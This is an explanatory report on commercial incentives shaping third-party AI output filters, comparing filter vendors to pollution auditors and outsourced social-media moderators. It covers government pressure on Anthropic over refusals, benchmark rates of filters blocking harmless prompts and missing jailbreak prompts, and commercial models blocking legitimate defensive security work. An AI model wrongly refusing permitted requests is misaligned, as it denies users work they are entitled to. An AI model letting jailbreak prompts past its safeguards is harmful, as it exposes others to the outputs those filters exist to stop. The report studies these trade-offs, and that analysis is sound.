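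Honest audits cut pollution here because the regulator was willing to act on bad results. When its own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, it warned the plant of closure or ordered its utilities cut off in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% for readings less than 1.5 times the limit. The dirtiest plants therefore had the most to fear from an honest report, and they made most of the cuts. Many of them still remained over the limit, so the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

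Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. The benefit figure depends on uncertain estimates of pollution damage. The cost of back-checking is better established, at about $180 per plant per year.

The experiment can't show which part of the new arrangement mattered most, because every treated plant received all of them. The sample was too small to test the parts separately, and the researchers doubted that some would work alone. Without back-checks, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still invent readings. If factories still chose their auditors, they could look for lenient ones even if a central pool paid them.

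When the bonus began, reported pollution at treated plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants, although actual pollution was probably falling. This is some evidence that the bonus by itself made auditors more honest. But the bonus began at every treated plant at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have contributed.

### More frequent inspections

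In a separate arm of the experiment, government inspectors visited a random half of a larger group of plants more often, averaging 3.14 inspections a year compared with 1.39 at the others. The regulator cited these more frequently inspected plants for violations more than twice as often, but their pollution was only about 0.1 standard deviations lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

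Inspection can also reduce pollution if it is well targeted. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, attribute the weak result of the extra inspections to poor targeting, since the experiment required them to be random. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest as many as ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimate from a simulation that inspections the regulator chose would cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

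Governments have since adopted parts of the audit reform. Gujarat began requiring random assignment of auditors in 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* from J-PAL, the research network Duflo's team belongs to. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* adds that the auditors' work must also be double-checked. India's national rules of August 2025 also assign auditors at random, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. But Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that India still needs pooled fees, so that the audited firm doesn't pay the auditor directly. The experiment gives no estimate of how well random assignment would work without pooled fees.

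### Which conditions hold for filter vendors

A deployer can judge a filter's strictness more easily than a driver, who sees one result a year, can judge a vehicle testing station's. Before signing a contract, the deployer can run two vendors' filters on the same outputs without blocking anything and compare how often each would have blocked one.

Switching is also often cheap for a deployer that already uses a gateway, but it becomes more expensive once a vendor has spent months adjusting its detectors to that deployer. Customer size also matters. Losing one driver hardly hurt a New York station that ran about 600 tests a year, but a filter vendor with ten equal customers would lose a tenth of its income if one left.

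Filtering vendors are probably punished for leniency less often than inspectors in the other trades. An emissions testing station that fraudulently passes a dirty car breaks the law and can lose its license, whereas a vendor that supplies a lenient setting at the customer's request is normally doing what its contract requires.

The comparison is weaker on what the customer wants. A driver wants the car to pass and gains nothing from a strict test. A deployer usually buys a filter because some outputs would cost it money or embarrass it, so a vendor that let everything through would lose business too. Competition should therefore push vendors toward the threshold that suits the payer, such as the 10% in the image service example, rather than toward blocking nothing. A deployer that needs a filter only to satisfy an insurer or a large client is much more like the driver, because it benefits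 from having the filter whether or not it stops anything.

A deployer also has less need to look for a lenient vendor, since it can usually loosen the filter itself. Commercial pressure is therefore more likely to affect what the vendor still controls, such as how it trains its detectors and whether it offers very lenient settings. A vendor that refused to go below a minimum strictness could lose customers to more lenient competitors, as a strict inspector can. Microsoft can require approval for some settings partly because its filter comes with models that customers want anyway, which gives it more bargaining power than a company that sells only filters.

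New York's fixed fee may have made leniency unusually important in attracting customers, whereas filter vendors can compete on price, speed and accuracy instead. But price competition helps only if customers care about the quality of the inspection, and deployers may care little about missed harms that fall on other people. Gujarat's auditors competed on price, which drove the price of an audit below the cost of the measurements it was supposed to include.

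### Whether anyone would notice a lenient filter

In some ways a lenient filter should be easier to detect than a false pollution report. A factory's emissions change from day to day, so a back-check ten days later measures slightly different air and water. A stored AI answer doesn't change, so anyone with access to it can run the same text through another filter or ask people to judge it.

An examiner can also plant harmful outputs to see whether the filter stops them. Duflo and colleagues discuss a similar idea from economic theory, in which an employer secretly adds $20 to a cash register and checks whether the cashier reports the surplus. The equivalent in Gujarat would have been to ask factories to pollute more, which the researchers considered impractical. Sending forbidden text to a filter is easy, and it does no harm if no user sees the text.

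The examiner first needs access to the answers and settings, which the customer and vendor control. In Gujarat, auditors had to send their reports to the regulator, and back-checkers could visit the same smokestacks.

A false audit report contains a wrong number, and Gujarat's auditors revealed their false reporting by recording so many readings just below the limit. A lenient filter may leave no such evidence, because its scores can be accurate and its threshold can be one of the settings listed in the manual. Harm also can't be measured with a laboratory test, so reviewers who looked at the same answers would sometimes disagree about which ones the filter should have blocked.

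Random checks work less well when harmful outputs are rare. In Gujarat, more than 40% of the back-check readings at untreated plants were over the limit, so even a small sample contained many violations. If one in 10,000 of the answers a filter lets through is harmful, someone who reads 1,000 of them at random has only about a 10% chance of finding any harmful ones.

Reviewers could improve their chances of finding harmful answers the filter missed by concentrating on those that scored just below the threshold, much as Gujarat's regulator concentrated on the factories it expected to be dirtiest. But if the vendor's detector, which produces the scores, gives some harmful answers very low ones, this method will miss them, and reviewers would need a second vendor's filter or a much larger random sample to find them.

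## Pressure on AI services to refuse less or block more

Some customers press AI companies to refuse less. The best evidence comes from the US government, which openly demanded this of developers and contractors. For filter vendors, the evidence is mainly their own advertising and a few tests, so how far the pressure reaches them is largely an inference. Lawsuits and regulators create pressure to block more, which is sometimes stronger.

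### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the US Defense Department on terms that ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to use models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. His memo, quoted in R Street's *Tech leader*, also gave officials 180 days to write "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts.

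According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later court ruling, Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a three-day deadline on February 24 to accept the new term. Anthropic refused, and in March Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. That label lets the department remove Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using it in defense work.

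The two sides disagreed about whether Anthropic's limits had caused any trouble. Amodei wrote in *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions* that, as far as the company knew, the two exceptions had not held back the military's use of its models. The department pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. One official wrote that this raised concern that the company might disable its software, while Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. On either account, the department was worried about what Claude or Anthropic might refuse later rather than about a high refusal rate.

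Hegseth had relied on two different laws, and the courts have so far split. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing functions the department considered necessary (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

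Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the department had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic by September.

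Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. Even if it eventually wins, other developers have seen how much business a refusal can cost. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same designation.

A presidential memorandum in June widened the pressure by barring vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying a model the military depends on unless the government approves first. It also directed defense and intelligence agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*.

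All of this concerns the terms on which a developer sells its model, and no outside filter vendor was involved. The appeals court's reasoning could still matter to such vendors, because the majority read the law as covering any person who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. A vendor that tightens a filter in a routine update can make a working system start refusing requests. It is unclear whether a court would treat that as the same kind of risk.

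### A contract clause against refusals

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for much of the US government, came closer to regulating filters. Under its March 2026 draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, an AI system "must not refuse" to produce outputs or analyses because of the contractor's or a service provider's discretionary policies. The clause also gave the government a license to use the system for any lawful purpose.

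The draft added that the ban did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers that training produces. A contractor whose system refused too much would therefore have had to change something else, most obviously the filter. The law firm Gibson Dunn read the draft the same way, warning in *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) that it would limit refusals by filters and other guardrails beyond what the law requires.

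The draft would also have made contractors responsible for their service providers, defined as anyone outside the contract who directly or indirectly provides, operates or licenses an AI system. A filter vendor could plausibly have met that definition. If so, a contractor would have had to make its vendor switch off any block based on the vendor's own policy, or find another vendor.

*GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that GSA removed both the ban and the "any lawful purpose" license in June, after heavy criticism from industry.

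The final clause took effect on October 19. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that it requires contractors to tell the government within seven days about any change that materially weakens safety guardrails. This requirement favors strictness, but contractors must also report changes that degrade the system's performance, which might include a filter starting to block far more harmless answers.

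The government still has considerable power over its suppliers. It can suspend use of a model at any time, and the clause overrides a contractor's conflicting policies and terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, who thinks the wording leaves officials a little room to coerce vendors, though less than earlier drafts did.

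### What commercial buyers notice

Private customers rarely publish their demands, but some have acted on them. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports that security firms are moving toward AI models that refuse less, because commercial models sometimes block legitimate defensive work. This is fairly good evidence that refusals lose developers business, but weaker evidence about filter vendors, since a refusal can come from either the model's own training or a filter.

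Filter vendors advertise low rates of wrongful blocks, which suggests they think customers mind such blocks. When Check Point announced that it was buying Lakera, it advertised a detection rate above 98% and wrongful blocks below 0.5%, according to SalesTechStar's *Check Point Acquires Lakera to Deliver End-to-End AI Security for Enterprises*. *Gate AI* (2026), a benchmark published by a competitor of Lakera, notes that Lakera's product literature has advertised a wrongful-block rate as low as 0.1% to 0.2%. But a careful vendor would also want to advertise such figures, so they aren't evidence that anyone has loosened a filter.

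Developers also publish figures for the filters they build themselves. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's researchers changed an earlier version of their filter to reduce wrongful blocks, then ran the new one on 5,000 conversations from the company's chatbot. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The follow-up paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), reports refusals during the first week after each version went live and lists "acceptable refusal rates" as one of the newest version's merits. These are the developer's own measurements, not targets it promised to meet, but they show that a developer tries to limit extra refusals even when no outside customer sets the terms.

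A buyer can push vendors toward leniency without asking for it, because users complain about wrongful blocks right away, while a missed harm may surface months later in a news story or lawsuit, or nobody may ever connect it to the service.

Suppose a deployer tries two filters for a month each, and each month the model produces 100,000 answers, 100 of them harmful. The stricter filter wrongly blocks 500 answers and misses 10 harmful ones, while the more lenient filter wrongly blocks 100 and misses 50. If one wrongful block in ten leads to a complaint, the deployer receives 50 complaints about the stricter filter and 10 about the lenient one. If the deployer learns of only one in 200 missed harmful answers, there is a 78% chance that it hears of none of the 50 the lenient filter missed. The lenient filter therefore probably looks better to the deployer, although it let through five times as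 many harmful answers.

A deployer that renews its contracts on this basis rewards leniency, much as New York drivers did when they returned to inspection stations that had passed their cars. A vendor can also become more lenient without intending to if it trains its detectors on the mistakes customers report, since most of those reports will be about wrongful blocks.

None of these cases shows a customer dropping a filter vendor because it blocked too much. Such a loss could easily stay private, since the vendor would not want to advertise it and the customer would not want to announce buying a more lenient filter.

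### Tests of both kinds of mistake

A buyer could avoid favoring filters that block too little by testing for missed harms as well as wrongful blocks. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* tested for both on three large, unnamed cloud platforms. Unit 42 is the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, which sells its own AI filter, so it had a commercial interest in finding faults in the platforms' filters.

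The researchers finished the tests before March 10, 2025. They set every filter to its strictest level and sent each platform 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 malicious ones that had already got past a model's defenses in earlier research. The filters on users' prompts gave these results:

| | Harmless prompts blocked | Malicious prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Platform 1 | 0.1% | 53% |
| Platform 2 | 0.6% | 91% |
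| Platform 3 | 13.1% | 92% |

A buyer who looked only at wrongful blocks would choose Platform 1, which let through 58 of the 123 malicious prompts. Platform 2 let through 11, and wrongly blocked five more of every 1,000 harmless prompts than Platform 1 did. Extra strictness can achieve little. Platform 3 wrongly blocked 125 more prompts than Platform 2 but stopped only two more attacks. Most of the harmless prompts it blocked were math questions.

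Unit 42 learned much less about output filters. With the prompt filters turned off, the three output filters blocked two, one and none of the responses to the malicious prompts. These counts are low partly because the model had already declined many of the prompts, which left nothing harmful to block. Without a count of the harmful answers that the models did produce, nobody can calculate the share that the output filters missed. The output filters wrongly blocked almost no responses to the harmless prompts. The highest figure in the write-up is two in 1,000, but another passage puts that platform's total at zero.

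*Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (2025) tested named commercial products, again apparently on prompts and not on outputs. In one of its three scenarios, the results included:

| | Harmless prompts flagged | Malicious prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 5.7% | 50.1% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 6.6% | 36.4% |
| LLM Guard | 12.3% | 60.4% |

Lakera's wrongful-block rate here was more than ten times the advertised 0.5%, and its detection rate was about half the advertised 98%. A buyer therefore can't assume the advertised rates will hold for its own traffic, though the gap doesn't prove that the advertising was false. A filter can do worse on test prompts than on ordinary traffic, and Lakera's manual gives under 0.5% as typical only after its engineers have adjusted the filter for a customer. The advertised figures are also hard to check without knowing which prompts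 the vendor used.

### Telling accuracy from leniency

A service may start refusing less for a good reason. A more accurate filter blocks fewer harmless answers without missing more harmful ones. The refusal rate can also fall without any change to the filter, because users have begun asking for different things or because the developer has retrained the model to decline less often.

In the second table, Lakera Guard flagged more of the malicious prompts than Azure Prompt Shield and fewer of the harmless ones, so it was the more accurate of the two on this test at the settings used. Lakera Guard is harder to compare with LLM Guard, which caught more attacks but flagged more than twice as many harmless prompts. Lakera's filter might have produced the same result with a lower threshold.

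Such cases can be settled by adjusting the thresholds until both filters wrongly block the same share of harmless text, then comparing how many harms each one catches. *Gate AI* uses this method for most of its comparisons with Lakera, taking Lakera's wrongful-block rates from other researchers' tests and setting its own filter to match. The method is fair even though the company behind the paper sells a rival product, but the choice of test prompts can still favor one side.

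The same method works for two versions of one vendor's filter. Suppose a deployer keeps 10,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful human-labeled outputs. The old version blocks 100 of the harmless outputs and 900 of the harmful ones. The new version, at the vendor's default settings, blocks only 40 of the harmless outputs but also only 850 of the harmful ones. From those figures alone, the new version could be the old filter with a higher threshold.

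The deployer then lowers the new version's threshold until it also wrongly blocks 100 harmless outputs. If it still catches about 900 harmful ones, the filter is no more accurate and the vendor has only made it more lenient. If it catches 930, the filter is better, but the vendor has used the improvement to reduce wrongful blocks and has let missed harms rise from 100 to 150. In that case, the vendor could truthfully announce that its filter had become more accurate, even though the people harmed by the missed outputs would be worse off.

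To run this test on a real service, an examiner would need stored outputs, labels from people who don't work for the vendor or the payer, and a record of when the threshold and filter version changed. A service can easily publish a falling refusal rate, but the rate proves very little without this evidence. The labeled outputs must also be new to the vendor, because it could have trained its detectors on any it had already seen.

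### Pressure to block more

Some payers have strong reasons to want a stricter filter, because lawsuits and fines shift more of the cost of missed harms onto them. If courts made the payer in the image service example bear 49, rather than 9, of the 99 lost through each missed harm, its best threshold would fall from 10% to 2%.

Character.AI, a service on which people talk with AI characters, is the clearest case of pressure to block more. In October 2024, Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking with one of its chatbots, died by suicide. Two Texas families sued that December. Within days, the company announced a separate model for teenagers that filtered answers more conservatively than the one for adults, and the Texas attorney general opened an investigation into how Character.AI and other companies treated children.

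In October 2025, Character.AI went much further and announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, citing questions from regulators among its reasons. The timing doesn't prove that the lawsuits caused each change, since the company also faced bad publicity and may have made some of these decisions anyway. But commercial advantage alone doesn't easily explain why a company would stop offering its main product to a whole group of users.

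Character.AI built its own models and announced these measures as its own, so it was both the developer and the deployer. A filter vendor serving such a company would probably be asked to block more, and would become stricter to keep the customer. Legal pressure can also end harmless conversations along with harmful ones, as happened when Character.AI closed open-ended chat to teenagers. A company that fears a lawsuit has little reason to consider the harmless conversations it blocks.

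App stores and advertisers can have a similar effect without going to court. Apple requires apps with user-generated content to have a way to filter objectionable material, and it can remove apps that break its rules. Removal could be worse than a fine for a deployer that reaches most of its customers through phones. Advertisers can withdraw within a day if their brands appear beside offensive content, but that matters only to services that depend on advertising.

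All these pressures depend on someone noticing the harm and tracing it to the service. Garcia could find and read her son's conversations, but a teenager whose face appears in a deepfake may never learn which image generator produced it, in which case the company that could have blocked the image faces no lawsuit or complaint.

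## What outsourced content moderation shows

Social media companies have paid outside firms to apply their content rules for more than a decade. The work resembles output filtering because an outsider decides whether text or images stay up under the customer's policy. Journalists and courts have uncovered far more about moderation contracts than anyone has about filter vendors' contracts. Almost all of this evidence concerns Facebook moderators (Facebook's parent company was renamed Meta in 2021), so applying it to filter vendors is an inference.

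### How platforms buy moderation

In 2007, Facebook settled with New York's attorney general by promising to take down pornographic posts within 24 hours of a user flagging them. Its staff soon couldn't keep up. Outsourcing cost less than hiring, and it let Facebook add or cut moderators quickly in regions where it had no office or didn't know the language. The consulting firm Accenture began moderating for Facebook in 2012, according to The Irish Times' *The silent partner cleaning up Facebook for $500m a year*, a reprint of a 2021 New York Times investigation. Facebook sent employees to Manila and Warsaw to teach Accenture's workers its software and rules.

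Later contracts divide the work in the same way. The client writes the rules, supplies the software and audits the results, while the contractor finds and manages the moderators. Some clients control more than that. Facebook dictated nearly everything about its contract with Cognizant, an IT services company, including the office decor, according to The Verge Today (2019). By 2020, about 15,000 people moderated Facebook and Instagram, and NYU Stern's *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* found that the overwhelming majority worked for contractors.

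Contractors of this kind usually charge by staff hours or volume of work, and the client expects them to meet targets for speed and quality. An hourly fee, like Amazon's charge for the amount of text checked, gives the contractor no direct reason to be strict or lenient. The pressure on its decisions comes from the targets and the client's power to end the contract.

The outsourcing company Sama moderated Facebook posts for most of sub-Saharan Africa from an office in Nairobi. *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop* (Perrigo 2022) reports that Sama's moderators had about 50 seconds for each item, or nearly 580 items in an eight-hour day, and had to make the correct call at least 84% of the time. Meta said that it asks contractors to let moderators take as long as they need. One moderator agreed that the pressure came from Sama's managers, but thought they applied it because they feared the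 consequences of dissatisfying Facebook. If he was right, a client can lead a contractor to set strict targets without writing them into the contract.

### What the quality score measures

*The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America* (Newton, 2019) describes how Facebook scored moderators at Cognizant's Phoenix office. A moderator there made about 1,500 decisions a week. Facebook picked 50 or 60 of them at random, a second Cognizant employee reviewed those, and Facebook's own staff then checked some of the reviews. Facebook called the result "accuracy", but it measured how often the reviewers agreed with the moderator. Removing the right post for the wrong reason counted as a mistake.

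One moderator told Newton that if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious sale of heroin, the decision would count as correct in his score. He also had to leave up a post calling for the sterilization of autistic people, which he found offensive, because Facebook's policy did not protect autism the way it protected race and gender. Removing the post would have lowered his score.

An invented example shows how far this measure can differ from good judgement. Suppose two moderators each review 1,000 posts, including 40 that the client's rules allow but an independent panel would consider harmful. Each moderator makes 15 careless mistakes on the other posts. The first follows the rules and leaves the 40 posts up, while the second removes them.

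| | Agreement with the client | Agreement with the independent panel |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the client's rules | 98.5% | 94.5% |
| Removes the 40 disputed posts | 94.5% | 98.5% |

Cognizant's contract for its office in Tampa, Florida, required 98% accuracy, a target the office never consistently met, according to Packt Hub. Under that target, the first moderator passes and the second fails. The result would be the same if the client's rules required removing 40 harmless posts and the second moderator left them up. The score therefore rewards following the client's rules, which can make a contractor either stricter or more lenient than an independent judge would be.

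Facebook's audit looks much like the back-checks in Gujarat, where someone else repeated a random sample of each auditor's measurements. But Facebook wrote the rule, chose the sample and made the final decision on what counted as a mistake, while the factories in Gujarat didn't set the pollution limits or take the second measurement.

The samples were also too small to score individuals reliably. If each sample contained 60 posts, a moderator who agreed with the reviewers on 95% of all decisions would still score below the Phoenix target of 95% about one week in three. Agreement across the whole office was much easier to measure, because about 1,000 people moderated there. Samples of that size would cover at least 50,000 decisions a week, enough to estimate overall agreement to within a fraction of a percentage point. A contractor that quietly applied its own standards across an office would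 therefore have little chance of hiding it.

A Kenyan judge treated targets of this kind as evidence of who was in charge. In June 2023, the judge temporarily stopped Meta and Sama from laying off 260 moderators in Nairobi. The court found that Meta was the moderators' "primary or principal" employer because it set their work and performance standards, and that Sama was "merely the agent" (Mc Laughlin, 2023, *Kenyan employment court rules that Meta must provide psychological care*). The judge also relied on the moderators' use of Meta's technology, according to Nairobi Law Monthly's *Blow to Meta as court rules in favour of content moderators*.

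This was an interim ruling under employment law, and the moderators' $1.6 billion claim was still open in April 2026. But the case illustrates how a contractor can lose organizational independence to a client. Meta could direct Sama's decisions through the rules, the software and the score, without owning Sama or appointing its leaders.

### What platforms gain from outsourcing

There is a good case for scoring moderators by agreement. Thousands of people have to treat the same post in the same way, and if each applied personal standards, the outcome for users would depend on which moderator reviewed their post. Somebody has to write the common rules, and the platform is an obvious candidate.

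Outsourcing helped Facebook review more posts, in more languages and at all hours. Accenture's moderator workforce grew from about 300 in 2015 to about 3,000 in 2016. By 2018, Facebook said contract labor gave it round-the-clock review in more than 50 languages at more than 20 sites. Sama's Nairobi office alone covered at least 11 African languages. A team that had struggled to meet a 24-hour deadline could hardly have done this by itself, so outsourcing probably made moderation faster.

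The evidence on consistency is weaker. Phoenix usually scored between the high 80s and low 90s, and was at about 92% when Newton wrote, but there is no score for Facebook's own employees doing the same work. Facebook also caused some of the disagreement. It sent out new guidance almost daily, and six current and former workers told Newton they had made mistakes after seeing an outdated instruction at the top of their feed.

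Reviewing content quickly can also mean missing harm. Facebook's guidelines told moderators to approve a video after the first 15 seconds if the title, transcript, thumbnail and top comments looked innocent and nobody had flagged a specific later moment. Meta said this kept moderators from wasting time on long videos that didn't appear to break the rules. Perrigo found several long videos from Ethiopia with hate speech or incitement well into the recording, including a two-hour one that stayed up for at least three months after a rights group reported it. The guideline might explain the delay, but Perrigo doesn't establish that a moderator approved that video after watching its opening.

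### Whether contractors could challenge a rule

Moderators in Phoenix could send difficult questions to Facebook, but every moderator Newton asked said that Cognizant's managers discouraged it, apparently for fear of annoying the client. The managers sometimes made up rules instead. When Facebook's standards didn't clearly cover images of choking during sex, a team leader decided to allow them unless the fingers pressed into the skin. Cognizant therefore had some discretion only where Facebook's rules were unclear, and used it to avoid raising a problem.

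Accenture's workers described a similar obstacle. A former moderator in Texas said they risked a reprimand if they went around their managers to write to Facebook about content, which made Facebook slower to learn of problems. Facebook replied that anyone reviewing content could raise concerns.

At Sama, a more senior "quality analyst" reviewed some moderation decisions, and the analyst's verdict was final. Facebook employees visited Nairobi every few months to explain new policies and answer moderators' questions, but employment contracts forbade unauthorized contact with Facebook. Sama brought a disciplinary charge for such contact against Jason White, an analyst, who believed it was because he had emailed a Facebook employee about his pay. The same ban would have applied to a worker with a complaint about a content rule.

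None of these accounts describes a contractor persuading Facebook to change a rule. That may partly be because reporters mostly investigated pay and trauma, and because a contractor that changed a client's mind in private would have had no reason to announce it. The discouragement of moderators' questions is stronger evidence that contractors had little influence over the rules, since a contractor with real influence would want to hear about the rules' faults from the people applying them.

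### Whether they could speak in public

Everyone Newton interviewed in Phoenix had signed an agreement not to discuss the work or even to acknowledge that Facebook was Cognizant's client. In Tampa, the nondisclosure agreement was 14 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Facebook content moderators describe the total depravity of their jobs* (2019). The secrecy has the legitimate purposes of protecting moderators from angry users and protecting users whose private posts the moderators read. But it also stops a contractor's staff from telling the public that a rule works badly.

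Accenture and Facebook rarely acknowledged their relationship, and when the New York Times asked about it in 2021, neither company's spokesperson named the other company. But Accenture had begun listing content moderation as a business risk in its annual report in October 2020. Investors could learn from this that the work could bring Accenture bad publicity and lawsuits, but not how well Facebook's rules worked.

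Sama's second contract with Meta shows why a contractor may fear losing a client if its workers talk to the press. Sama stopped moderating Facebook in 2023 but continued to label data for Meta's AI systems. In February 2026, some of its workers told two Swedish newspapers that this work included intimate footage from Meta's camera glasses. Meta paused the work and then ended the contract less than two months after the reports. Sama said that 1,108 people would lose their jobs.

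According to a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, Meta said that Sama didn't meet its standards. Sama said Meta had never notified it of any failure, and a Kenyan workers' organization alleged that the standards were "standards of secrecy". The timing supports the allegation, but the two explanations may overlap, because a company that handles private recordings can reasonably require its suppliers to keep them confidential. Other suppliers would draw much the same lesson from either explanation, because Sama lost a major contract soon after its workers spoke out, even though it hadn't published anything itself.

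### Whether they could refuse the work

Contractors were legally able to leave. The main cases ended as follows:

| Contractor and work | Reported value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture, moderation and other services | At least $500 million a year | Kept the contracts after internal debates in 2017 and 2019 |
| Cognizant, moderation | $200 million over two years | Announced its withdrawal in 2019 |
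| Sama, moderation | $3.9 million in 2022 | Announced its withdrawal in January 2023 |
| Sama, AI data labeling | Undisclosed | Meta ended the contract in 2026 |
| Telus, moderation in Barcelona | Not reported | Meta ended the contract, and Telus cut 2,062 jobs in 2025 |

The Cognizant figure comes from a former employee, according to CRN's *Cognizant Getting $200M From Facebook To Moderate Violent Content*. The company announced its withdrawal a few months after Newton's reports on Phoenix and Tampa, and expected to lose at least $240 million in revenue and cut about 6,000 jobs. Facebook planned to move some of the work to another contractor, Genpact, in Texas, according to NDTV's *Cognizant to exit some content moderation businesses*. Cognizant escaped the bad publicity, but its departure gave Facebook no evident reason to change its rules.

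Sama's withdrawal followed a similar course, nearly a year after Perrigo's investigation. TIME reported that the moderation contract employed about 3% of Sama's staff and that the company blamed its exit on the economic climate. A legal charity supporting the moderators said that another outsourcing firm, Majorel, would take over the work. Sama gave up a small contract but kept Meta as a customer, so it still lost business when Meta ended the labeling contract three years later.

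Accenture's moderation contracts with Facebook brought in only a small fraction of its revenue. Its chief executive, Pierre Nanterme, questioned the ethics of the work in 2017, and his successor, Julie Sweet, ordered a review in 2019. Accenture then warned moderators in writing about the psychological risks and required senior management to approve any new moderation client, but it kept the Facebook contracts because, according to people involved, the client was too valuable to lose.

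A contractor may not be able to drop a client even if that client provides only a small share of its income. The executives who run a large account may depend on it even if the company doesn't, and Accenture also valued Facebook as a way into Silicon Valley. Smaller contractors have less choice. In 2021, TaskUs, another moderation company, got about $150 million a year from Facebook, a third of its business.

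Trauma, reputation and cost were the main reasons for these decisions. The reports don't describe any contractor refusing to enforce a particular rule because it thought the rule was wrong. So they show that a contractor can leave a whole line of work, but not that it can refuse an instruction and keep the contract.

### Contracts and jobs cut in 2025 and 2026

Telus, a Canadian company, had moderated posts for Meta in Barcelona since 2018, in languages including Spanish, Catalan, French and Hebrew. It laid off 2,062 workers after Meta ended the contract. In September 2026, a minority union asked a Barcelona court to cancel the layoffs, calling them retaliation, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). The union said more than half of the affected workers had begun legal action over unequal pay, and some had complained of psychological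 harm.

Lawyers for Meta and Telus told the court that the reasons were economic, and Meta's lawyer described the relationship with the contractor as "purely commercial". The court had not said when it would rule. If the union is right, the workers angered the companies by complaining about pay and conditions, not by how strictly they moderated.

Meta had a broader reason to end such contracts. In March, it announced that it would rely less on outside vendors for content enforcement and more on its own AI systems (Meta, 2026). It said that in early tests the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the vendors Meta has used. By June, AI was doing half of Meta's content review, and *Meta plans to replace 90%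 of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta expected the share to grow by the end of the year.

By November, Meta was reporting that the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations. But some of its employees told the Guardian that the AI missed nuance, particularly outside English, and removed posts it should have left up, as summarized in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Both accounts could be true, since an average can improve while results in some languages get worse. Meta also runs the tests and writes the rules, so its figures may measure agreement with Meta, much as the old accuracy score did.

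TikTok has also cut jobs, though the largest recent cuts were among its own employees. In July 2026 it announced that it wanted to cut 667 jobs in Ireland, 40% of its workforce there, mainly in the department that handles moderation and safety. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) also lists earlier cuts of 300 moderation jobs in London, 300 in the Netherlands and 150 in Germany. TikTok later said it would create 320 new jobs in Ireland, leaving a net loss of about 300, according to *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (The Irish Times, 2026).

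A union representing tech workers warned in an open letter that the Irish cuts threatened the jobs of the specialists who write TikTok's rules as well as those who apply them. Moving moderation in-house evidently doesn't protect it from the company's other priorities. At about the same time, the European Commission was accusing TikTok of failing to protect minors, but the threat of a fine didn't stop the plan.

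### Meta's fact-checking programme

Meta used a different design for false claims. From December 2016, it paid news agencies and specialist organizations to fact-check posts on its platforms. The fact-checkers chose which claims to examine, did their own reporting and reached their own verdicts. Meta decided how to act on a verdict, for example by attaching a warning label or showing the post to fewer people. It also decided which posts the programme covered, and it exempted politicians' posts.

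Unlike moderation contractors, the fact-checkers didn't have to match Meta's own opinion of whether a claim was true. They could also publish an article explaining their verdict, which readers could then check. When a moderator removes a post, the public normally gets no explanation.

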